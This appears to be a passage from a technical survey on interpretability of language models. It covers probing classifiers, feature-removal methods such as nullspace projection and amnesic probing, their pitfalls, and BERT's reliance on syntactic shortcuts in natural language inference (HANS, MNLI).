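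Even if a fine-tuned model's answers shifted exactly as the odds formula predicts, that would not show that the model computes odds. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) makes this point about models trained to imitate a Bayesian decision maker. Many different beliefs can lead to the same choice, so a model can choose as a Bayesian would without forming the beliefs a Bayesian would hold.

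## Removing or blocking a feature to test whether it is used

The toy classifier has two weights, which show how much it relies on each feature. Nobody can read this directly from BERT's millions of parameters, and a probe shows only that BERT's later layers could use a feature. To find out whether they do, researchers remove the feature from the activations, or block the path it travels along, and check whether the output changes.

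### Features that a task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a feature was useless, then looked for that feature in the activations. The task was natural language inference, judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They filtered a large dataset to keep only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense hardly varied in this training set, so it couldn't help predict the label. They built similar sets in which all the subjects, or all the direct objects, were singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

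The table gives probe accuracy, in percent, for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Feature | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, feature constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, feature constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
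| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making the feature useless changed accuracy by less than one point here, and lowered it by at most 2.6 points in the other networks that started from pretrained vectors. Those vectors supplied much of the information, since accuracy was far lower when the network started from random ones. But it was still above chance, even though the task gave the network no reason to represent the feature. (The program that selected the pairs made some errors. Its labels matched an existing set only 88% to 89% of the time, so the features weren't perfectly constant.)

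Ravichander and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which a network had to judge whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into half the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it in the network's representations well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded it less, so a network with spare capacity may simply keep information that training doesn't remove.

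### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravichander and colleagues designed their task, so they knew the feature was useless. To test a model that someone else has already trained, researchers need a way to remove a feature. A common method is iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced to remove information such as gender from text representations.

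A linear probe with weights **w** scores an activation vector **x** by the product **w**·**x**. It can therefore use only the part of **x** that lies along **w**. Subtracting that part gives

**x**′ = **x** − (**w**·**x** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**,

which scores 0 whatever **x** was. For example, if **w** is (0.6, 0.8) and **x** is (2, 1), the score is 2. The projection subtracts 2**w**, or (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The vectors that score 0 form the nullspace of the probe, and this operation moves **x** to the nearest one, so it disturbs the representation as little as possible while making this particular probe useless.

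One projection is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same information. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the activations.
2. Project all the activations onto the classifier's nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again.
4. Stop when no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

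Each round leaves fewer dimensions, and features with many possible values use them up faster.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on context-free word vectors. Before any projection, a linear classifier perfectly separated words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network trained on the same projected vectors still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The procedure removes only the information a linear classifier can use, so a transformer's later layers, which are nonlinear, may still use what remains.

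### Word prediction after removal

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the procedure to BERT. They removed a feature from the 768-dimensional vectors of the last layer, passed the edited vectors to the final step that predicts words, and measured how much accuracy fell. Deleting any dimensions can lower accuracy, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In their first experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

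| Feature removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Word class, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Word class, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
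| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing word class, in its 12-tag version, lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them left only 30 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions was almost as harmful.

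Elazar and colleagues also compared the six features and found that a probe's accuracy did not predict the effect of removal (rank correlation below 0.1, *p* = 0.871). With only six features, however, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The comparison also depends on how many directions each feature required, so Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the features by importance. Subtracting the damage from random removal raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.58, which is still compatible with no relation. The phrase boundaries do show that a model need not use a feature with a high probe score, but six features are too few to show that probe scores are useless as a guide.

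They then repeated the experiment with each word hidden from BERT, as in pretraining. Removing the 12-tag word classes lowered accuracy from 57% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words, from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, compared with 43% to 34% on nouns. After the removal, BERT predicted "rotate" where the text had "and", and "final" where it had "a". BERT replaced 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks with a noun or verb before the removal, and 3,982 after it. These errors are better evidence that BERT uses word class than the fall in accuracy alone, because a model that had lost information about word class should make this kind of mistake.

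The effect also depended on the layer. When words were hidden, removing phrase boundaries at the last layer lowered accuracy by about 1 point, but removing them at the middle layers lowered it more. Word class mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could extract it accurately only near the top. When Elazar and colleagues removed a feature from one layer, later layers sometimes recovered it. Finding no effect at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model never uses the feature.

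### When removal hits the wrong target

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the directions a probe finds may not belong to the feature. If the feature correlates with something else the model needs, the probe will tend to use both, and projecting out those directions will damage both.

They prove that this can happen even when the feature's own dimensions would give the probe perfect accuracy. Suppose that one dimension of a representation encodes a person's gender and another their profession, and that a probe uses only the gender dimension. If profession happens to predict gender for the few examples closest to the probe's decision boundary, tilting the probe slightly towards profession moves those examples farther from the boundary. Training that maximizes the margin will therefore tilt the probe, although its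 accuracy was already 100%. Soudry and colleagues showed that ordinary training of a linear classifier approaches this maximum-margin solution.

For example, let the first coordinate be profession and the second gender, and let the tilted gender probe again have weights (0.6, 0.8). Two people with the same profession have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2). A classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate gives both the same, correct label. Projecting out the probe's direction turns the vectors into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2), and the classifier now mislabels the first person. A researcher who saw this drop in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

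Removing random directions would not expose this mistake, because random directions are not particularly related to profession. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT's output layer the true value of the removed feature and retrained it. They took a recovery in accuracy as evidence that the removal had been selective, and accuracy did recover for most features. But it would also recover in the example, because a retrained classifier that knows each person's gender can work out the profession from what is left of the vector. When the words were hidden, the control was even easier to pass, because the true word class of a hidden word is information that BERT didn't fully have before the removal. With that information, accuracy rose to 66.5%, compared with 57% originally.

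Kumar and colleagues tested the objection on three language tasks and a synthetic one. The more strongly the unwanted feature correlated with the task, the more task information the projection destroyed, until the classifier did no better than chance. They also tried classifiers that did not use the unwanted feature. After projection, these either began to use it or became less accurate. Each further round of projection shrinks the vectors, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

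Removing a feature can thus give misleading results. It may damage something else, which makes the model appear to use a feature that it doesn't. It may also leave the feature in a nonlinear form that the model can still read, so a feature the model uses appears unused.

Some researchers have developed better removal methods. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a single projection based on class averages. It hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) targets the nonlinear information that linear removal leaves behind by projecting along the gradients of a nonlinear probe, without reducing the number of dimensions. Both methods were designed for fairness rather than for testing whether a feature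 is used, and both can still remove correlated features along with the intended one. For example, if men and women in the data tend to have different professions, the difference between their average vectors will also include profession.

### Grammatical number in BERT

Removing a feature can be more informative when the task requires that feature. Word prediction draws on many kinds of information, so a fall in accuracy could have many causes. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) instead tested subject-verb agreement. BERT is given a Wikipedia sentence with the verb hidden, similar to "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", and succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". It can't do this reliably without using the fact that the subject is singular.

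They removed number either from the subject noun or from the position of the hidden verb, one layer at a time. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points:

| Layer | Number removed from the subject | Number removed from the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

Removing equally many random directions lowered performance by at most 1 point in any of BERT's 12 layers. BERT therefore appears to use grammatical number, first at the noun and later at the verb. The noun column also shows that BERT can represent a feature without using it there. A linear probe can read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but from layer 9 onwards, removing it from the subject no longer affects the choice of verb, presumably because the information has already moved to other positions.

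To check whether the procedure removes too much, Lasri and colleagues removed the directions that encode number in verbs from the subject noun, then did the reverse. Neither removal had much effect, so BERT stores number differently in nouns and verbs, and deleting dozens of probe directions isn't harmful in itself. This does not fully answer Kumar and colleagues, because the directions found for nouns could also carry other information the task needs, such as which noun is the subject.

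Lasri and colleagues supported this result with a different intervention, blocking attention between words instead of changing the vectors. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the verb position from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 points when they stopped every word from attending to it. The effect was largest when they blocked layers 2 to 8. Most of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words. This method doesn't use a probe, so a tilted probe can't explain the result, and it places the transfer in roughly the same layers as the removals do. However, it blocks all information from the subject, not only its number.

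### Brackets and a single attention link

In natural text, nobody knows exactly what a model has to compute. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) therefore used an artificial language of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". Every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so to predict a closing bracket, a model has to find that opener and copy its type. They trained small transformers from scratch, with two layers and one attention mechanism per layer, on sequences with 20 to 40 types of bracket.

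They probed for two features of the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point, and distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that describes the nesting. They then removed the directions that the probes had found, and recorded accuracy on pairs of brackets at least 10 positions apart. Removing depth made no difference in the harder versions of the task. For distance, they removed subspaces of different sizes from a model with 64 dimensions:

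| Dimensions removed | Fall in accuracy, distance directions | Fall in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

This is the opposite of the result for word class in BERT, where the directions that a probe found mattered less to the output than random ones, at least when the researchers removed only a few.

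In the second layer, each closing bracket directed about 98% of its attention to the matching opener. When Sharma and colleagues masked that link, accuracy fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they masked a random link. The model evidently depends on the link, as expected in a task where the answer is the opener's type.

These numbers make the contrast between the two interventions look clearer than it is. Masking a link blocks everything that would pass through it, while removing directions removes only what a probe found. Sharma and colleagues also removed the direction that their probe associated with the identity of the matching opener. The model certainly uses this feature, and the probe read it with 100% accuracy, yet removing the direction had a much smaller effect than masking the link. If removing directions has little effect even for a feature that the model must use, this method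 can't show that depth and distance are unused.

The layer at which a feature is removed also matters. The probes read the output of the final layer, after the model has already retrieved the opener, so removing depth there would not reveal whether an earlier step had used it. Similarly, removing number from BERT's nouns at layer 11 does not reveal its use at layer 3. Sharma and colleagues found signs of such earlier use. Attention compares two vectors computed from the activations, a query from one position and a key from another. When they removed the distance directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the correct opener fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the decoded directions. They compared this result with removal from the activations rather than with removal of random directions, so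 some of the fall may be general damage.

Distance was also hard to decode. The distance probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true values and were less accurate than always predicting the average. The depth probe did better, with a correlation of 0.67.

The last experiment used English sentences generated from a template. Each had one subject and up to three phrases that each contained another noun, singular or plural at random. Models with the same small architecture, again trained from scratch, matched the verb to the subject more than 99% of the time. Masking the link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The model from the fourth run had learned to use the first layer as well, and failed only when the researchers masked the link in both layers. A probe recovered whether the subject was singular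 or plural with at least 99% accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues present this as the same gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses, but they don't report removing decoded directions for these sentences. They do show that the model depends on a route from subject to verb, which agrees with the finding that BERT uses grammatical number. They also show that two runs on the same data can learn different routes, so the result of an intervention on one trained model may not hold for another.

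### When a readable feature becomes usable

Each Pythia model was saved at many points during pretraining, so researchers can follow a feature over time. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000. Xun used short prompts with a designated answer, including some with distracting cues and some where the answer differed from what the model would normally predict.

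Xun trained a linear probe to read the target variable from the activations at each of the 48 combinations of size and step. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the change in the model's preference for the answer with the change caused by random directions. This tests whether adding a readable direction changes the model's output, not whether the model needs the information.

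From step 1,000, the probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 99% of the time at every model size. The models' own answers took far longer to reflect the variable. By the same measure, the largest model's output rose from 52% to 91% over training and passed 90% only at the last checkpoint. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 cases. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the output away from the answer. The only positive effect was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 tests would cross Xun's threshold by chance.

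The models may carry the variable without using it, or the probe may have found a poor direction to push. Kumar and colleagues showed that a direction that separates examples well may include correlated features, and a model that stores a variable across several directions may hardly respond to a push along one of them. Xun reports that stronger pushes made no difference, so the pushes were not simply too weak. The direction could still be wrong, or the model could use the variable in some nonlinear way. The measurements were also least sensitive for the largest models. The biggest effect anywhere was 0.016 on the scale of the model's output scores, below the typical noise of 0.029 and 0.033 for the two largest sizes.

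The probe's early success is also hard to interpret. Its score starts at the maximum, so it can't show when the model learned the variable, and the variable may have been easy to read from the prompt itself. Probing an untrained copy of the model would have tested this, as in the earlier work on probes, but the study's first checkpoint is step 1,000.

Xun deserves credit for fixing the analysis in advance, but results were inconclusive for the two main hypotheses, which concerned whether the onset of control shifts with model size and with training time. For model size, the estimated slope was 0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. For training time, three model sizes supported one hypothesis and three were indeterminate. The account in which features become readable first and causal later has therefore not passed a test as a prediction. It also overstates the data, which show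 no lasting causal effect at any stage. A replication on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, gave similar results, but they counted only as "weak" under the analysis plan's rules. The study has a single author and needs independent replication with other kinds of intervention.

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports that removing information about correctness changed few answers in instruction-tuned models from several families other than Pythia. But there was little information to remove, since a probe trained on one model and applied to another predicted correctness with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. We would expect removing such a weak signal to have a small effect whether or not the models used it.

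### Present use and later preference

All these interventions test what a model computes with its current parameters, not which feature it would favour on a new task. BERT's use of number to choose a verb therefore doesn't show that it would prefer number to a surface feature after fine-tuning. A null result doesn't rule out such a preference either. From layer 9 onwards, a noun's number has no detectable effect on the verb, but it is still easy to decode, so a new classification layer could learn to use it.

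Interventions could still improve experiments on preference if researchers applied them after fine-tuning. When a classifier labels "A tall nurse sang" as the adjective rule requires, it may be responding to the adjective or to the number of words. Removing information about adjectives and checking whether the label changes would help to distinguish these explanations. The probe would have to be trained on sentences in which adjectives and "the" vary independently, because in an ambiguous training set they always occur together and the projection might remove both. The result would apply only to that classifier, so to learn which rule the pretrained model favours, researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning and count how often the resulting classifiers follow each rule.

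## Syntactic shortcuts in natural language inference

Researchers built the MSGS training sets to be ambiguous, but a real dataset can be ambiguous by accident if the people who write its examples habitually repeat certain patterns. The best-studied case is a natural language inference dataset on which fine-tuned BERT scored well while largely ignoring who did what to whom.

### The HANS test

In natural language inference (NLI), a model judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. BERT's training set for this task, MNLI, contains 392,702 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers were given the premises and wrote the hypotheses. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that workers often saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they had to write an entailed hypothesis.

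In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on natural language inference (NLI) data would learn three heuristics for predicting entailment. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The subsequence heuristic covers only hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent heuristic only those that are a complete phrase or clause in it. To test this, they built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set with 1,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from each of 30 templates. In half the pairs the premise entails the hypothesis, as the heuristics predict, and in the other half it doesn't. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label, non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%.

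The table gives a pair that each heuristic gets wrong, with BERT's accuracy in percent:

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
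| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

BERT scored 84% on new MNLI pairs. On HANS it answered "entailment" nearly every time, so its overall accuracy, about 55%, looks like that of random guessing. It did worst on the simplest case, where the hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the premise, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It got none of the non-entailed pairs of this kind right. It did better with conjunctions (39%) and with clauses after words like "if" and "unless" (about 50%).

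To rule out other explanations, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make the swapped sentence as plausible as the original, and used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction they needed. People found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors had a different pattern from the models' errors. The 95 crowdworkers who passed an attention check scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

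The researchers also tested three networks without BERT's pretraining. One of them received a parse tree of every sentence as part of its input, yet it scored only 2%, 6% and 11% on the pairs that contradict the three heuristics. Giving a model explicit syntax doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

### A nearly ambiguous training set

MNLI contains some evidence against each heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs to which each one applies (the lexical overlap row includes the other two, and the subsequence row includes the constituent row):

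| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 11% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 5% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 5% |

A statistic from Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, shows how strongly overlap predicts the label. If a feature were unrelated to the three labels, each label would go with about a third of the *n* pairs that have the feature. Where the actual proportion is *p*, the deviation in standard errors is

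*z* = (*p* − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/*n*).

For lexical overlap, *n* is 2,419 and *p* is 0.89 for entailment, so *z* is about 58.

Still, 11% is a much larger share of counterexamples than the 1% or less of inoculation sentences that changed most models' preferences in MSGS. Several differences could explain why 11% wasn't enough here. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. The other 128 come from many different constructions, whereas the inoculation sentences in any one MSGS task all demonstrate the same rule. Overlap pairs of either kind make up only 0.6% of MNLI, so a model that gets all the exceptions wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy.

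If models learn these shortcuts from the training data, changing the data should reduce their reliance on them without any change to the model. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write new NLI pairs, discarded those that strengthened correlations between labels and superficial features, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 13.3 percentage points. But their versions of MNLI were nearly twice as large as the original, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

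### Missing syntax or unused syntax

BERT might fail on HANS because pretraining didn't give it the necessary syntax, or because fine-tuning didn't lead it to use the syntax it had. Min and colleagues call these the representational inadequacy hypothesis and the missed connection hypothesis, and note that each could be true of different constructions. McCoy and colleagues favoured the missed connection hypothesis for BERT's errors with subjects and objects. Pretrained BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects, which it could hardly do without distinguishing subjects from objects, and McCoy and colleagues thought fine-tuning on MNLI was unlikely to have erased the distinction.

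The hypotheses predict different effects from adding counterexamples. If BERT already represents the relevant syntax, a few examples of one construction should be enough for it to start using that syntax, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If the syntax is missing, BERT will need many examples of each construction.

Min and colleagues swapped the subjects and objects of sentences from MNLI. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair "neutral". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times on each version. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS was 28% without the additions, 46% with 101 pairs, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and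 random labels didn't help, so showing the model that overlap can mislead was not enough.

An addition of about 0.1% thus changed BERT's behaviour a great deal, including on constructions that the new pairs didn't contain. Min and colleagues conclude that the additions led BERT to use abstract syntactic representations that it already had. But the detailed results also suggest a shallower explanation. The table gives accuracy in percent for ordinary fine-tuning and for fine-tuning with 405 added pairs. The third column, which isn't part of the original analysis, records whether the shared words keep the same order in the hypothesis as in the premise:

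| HANS pairs | Correct label | Same word order | MNLI only | With 405 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | No | 19 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | Non-entailment | No | 41 | 81 |
| Relative clause | Non-entailment | No | 33 | 77 |
| Conjunction | Non-entailment | No | 45 | 69 |
| Passive | Non-entailment | Yes | 1 | 29 |
| All subsequence pairs | Non-entailment | Yes | 5 | 25 |
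| All constituent pairs | Non-entailment | Yes | 13 | 23 |
| Passive | Entailment | No | 100 | 67 |
| Relative clause, word order changed | Entailment | No | 98 | 74 |
| Relative clause, left out | Entailment | Yes | 99 | 89 |
| Prepositional phrase, left out | Entailment | Yes | 100 | 85 |
| Conjunction | Entailment | Yes | 83 | 68 |
| All subsequence pairs | Entailment | Yes | 99 | 84 |
| All constituent pairs | Entailment | Yes | 99 | 97 |

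The rule "answer non-entailment if the words change order" fits every added pair and predicts much of this pattern. Performance on non-entailed pairs improved most where the order changes and stayed poor where it doesn't. Among the entailed pairs for the overlap heuristic, the two largest declines came where the order changes, which is where the rule is wrong. For example, "The tourists supported the authors" follows from "The authors were supported by the tourists" even though the nouns appear in the opposite order.

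The model can't be following this rule strictly, since it still accepts most of the entailed pairs in which the order changes. The rule also doesn't explain the improvement from 2% to 47% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", or why accuracy on entailed subsequence pairs fell by 29 points when the hypothesis left out a relative clause after the object and by 25 when it left out a prepositional phrase there. BERT probably began to use some syntax, but part of the improvement may come from a new surface rule about word order.

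Passives are the best candidate for syntax that BERT lacks. Min and colleagues also added passive sentences to the training data, and even with 1,215 of them, BERT got only 1% of the non-entailed passive pairs in HANS right. However, the added pairs had an active premise and a passive hypothesis, so the hypothesis contained words that were not in the premise, such as "by". In HANS, the premise is passive and contains every word of the hypothesis. The added pairs therefore gave BERT little evidence about the pairs it was tested on.

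An earlier experiment shows that BERT can learn these passives. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, after which BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. When they left some templates out of training and tested BERT on those, it scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects and 97% on non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases, but 0% on passives. If it had seen only entailed passives, it labeled every passive pair entailed, and if it had seen only non-entailed ones, it labeled every passive pair non-entailed. BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from passive premises to a label, similar to the one that Liu and colleagues found with "more than" and "less than".

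The added training examples also helped on an independent set of sentences comparing two things, such as a cat and a dog. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, as in HANS, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. Part of what BERT learned from the templates was therefore specific to short sentences.

### One hundred runs from the same starting point

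Further evidence that BERT had usable syntax comes from repeating ordinary fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. They varied only the starting values of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. The table gives the range and mean of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
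|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, non-entailed overlap pairs | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence pairs | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent pairs | 3 | 24 | 13 |

On MNLI, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. But on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, one run got two-thirds right and another got none. Every run started with the same pretrained parameters, so a gap in BERT's pretraining can't explain this difference. Such a gap could explain why every run failed on passives.

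The standard deviation on non-entailed overlap pairs was 12 points, so if the scores follow a normal distribution, two runs of the same method will differ by about 14 points on average. A researcher who compares two training methods with one run each could easily mistake a difference of this size for a real improvement. MNLI scores hardly vary between runs, so researchers can't use them to identify the runs that do better on these pairs.

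McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the training loss has many local minima that are about equally attractive, and that small differences decide which one a run reaches. *Linear mode connectivity* offers a way to examine this idea. Researchers take the parameters θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> of two fine-tuned models and compute the loss of the models in between,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ<sub>1</sub> + αθ<sub>2</sub>, for α from 0 to 1.

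If the loss stays low along the whole line between the two models, they lie in the same basin of the loss surface. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them along that line.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that sorting the 100 models by connectivity gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on the overlap pairs. Models that generalize lie in one basin, and those that behave as if word order didn't matter lie in another. The first group generalizes only in a relative sense, since even the best of the 100 models got only 55% of the non-entailed pairs right.

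Separate basins would also mean that the two-weight classifier used earlier to explain preference is an incomplete model of BERT. Its loss has no barriers, so it ends with the same rule wherever it starts, and further training can move it from the surface rule to the linguistic one. A BERT model in the wrong basin may stay there however long it trains on the same data.

### Retraining only the last layer

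Training BERT on MNLI with added examples changes all of its parameters, so the model might learn new syntax from those examples. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) developed a test, deep feature reweighting, that leaves nearly all the parameters unchanged. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and applies it more widely.

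A researcher first fine-tunes a model as usual on data with a shortcut, then discards its last layer and freezes the rest. She assembles a small set of new examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the task has three labels and the shortcut is either present or absent, she takes the same number of examples from each of the six combinations. She runs these examples through the frozen network and trains a new linear layer on the resulting activations. Kirichenko and colleagues train this layer ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights to make the result more stable.

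The new layer is a linear probe for the correct label, and together with the rest of the network it forms a working classifier. The usual measure is accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the classifier handles worst. On the photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background is the shortcut, this accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 91.1% with a new last layer. The ordinary network had therefore learned a good deal about the birds, even though it relied on the backgrounds.

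Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods designed to prevent shortcuts. One of these, group DRO, minimizes the loss on the worst combination instead of the average loss. It scored 90.6% on the birds without a new last layer and 90% with one. Across four image datasets and two text datasets, no such method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 percentage points once both had a new last layer. The researchers conclude that these methods mostly improve how the last layer weights the features and do little for the features themselves.

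Both text experiments used BERT. In one, the task was to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut was whether a comment mentioned a group such as women or Muslims. In the other, the task was MNLI, and the shortcut was a negation word such as "never" in the hypothesis, which often appears in examples labeled as contradiction. The MNLI result therefore doesn't show that a new last layer would fix the failures on HANS, where the model has to identify which noun is the subject.

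When last-layer retraining works, it shows that a linear layer can extract the information needed for the correct answer from the fine-tuned model's activations. But that information may not have been there before fine-tuning, which changed every layer and may have built the feature from exceptions to the shortcut in the training set. Training the same kind of layer on the original pretrained model's activations would help to show whether the information was already there.

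Success after retraining on balanced data also doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would use the linguistic feature. In the two-weight classifier, half the examples in balanced data contradict the surface rule, so the condition for following the linguistic feature after one step, *a*<sub>L</sub>² > (1 − 2*e*)*a*<sub>S</sub>², becomes *a*<sub>L</sub>² > 0. Any linguistic feature satisfies this, however small, because the surface feature no longer predicts the label. With the original data, the outcome again depends on how easily the model can extract each feature. Balancing the data also requires knowing what the shortcut is.

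### HANS and newer models

BERT still fails when researchers repeat the original experiment. In *UNMASK* (2026), which introduces a method for discovering shortcuts, BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on non-entailed overlap pairs after ordinary fine-tuning. Training designed to discount the discovered shortcuts raised the last figure to 54.3%, but with a spread of 18.9 points across three runs.

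There is much less evidence for large models, partly because developers stopped reporting NLI results. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper included an NLI score. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published results on HANS.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on HANS. The model scored 52.3% when given instructions and a few examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning. Amplifying several attention heads that help it process questions and relative clauses raised the score to at most 54.9%. Without separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs, we can't tell whether the model follows the overlap heuristic or guesses.

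Madaan and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with up to 405 billion parameters. All did rather poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt and much better with even one, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones. The researchers don't report separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs. The best models had more trouble with Adversarial NLI, a later test that people wrote to fool models, and none scored above 70% on it. But that test covers many kinds of difficulty, so a low score on it isn't evidence of a syntactic shortcut.

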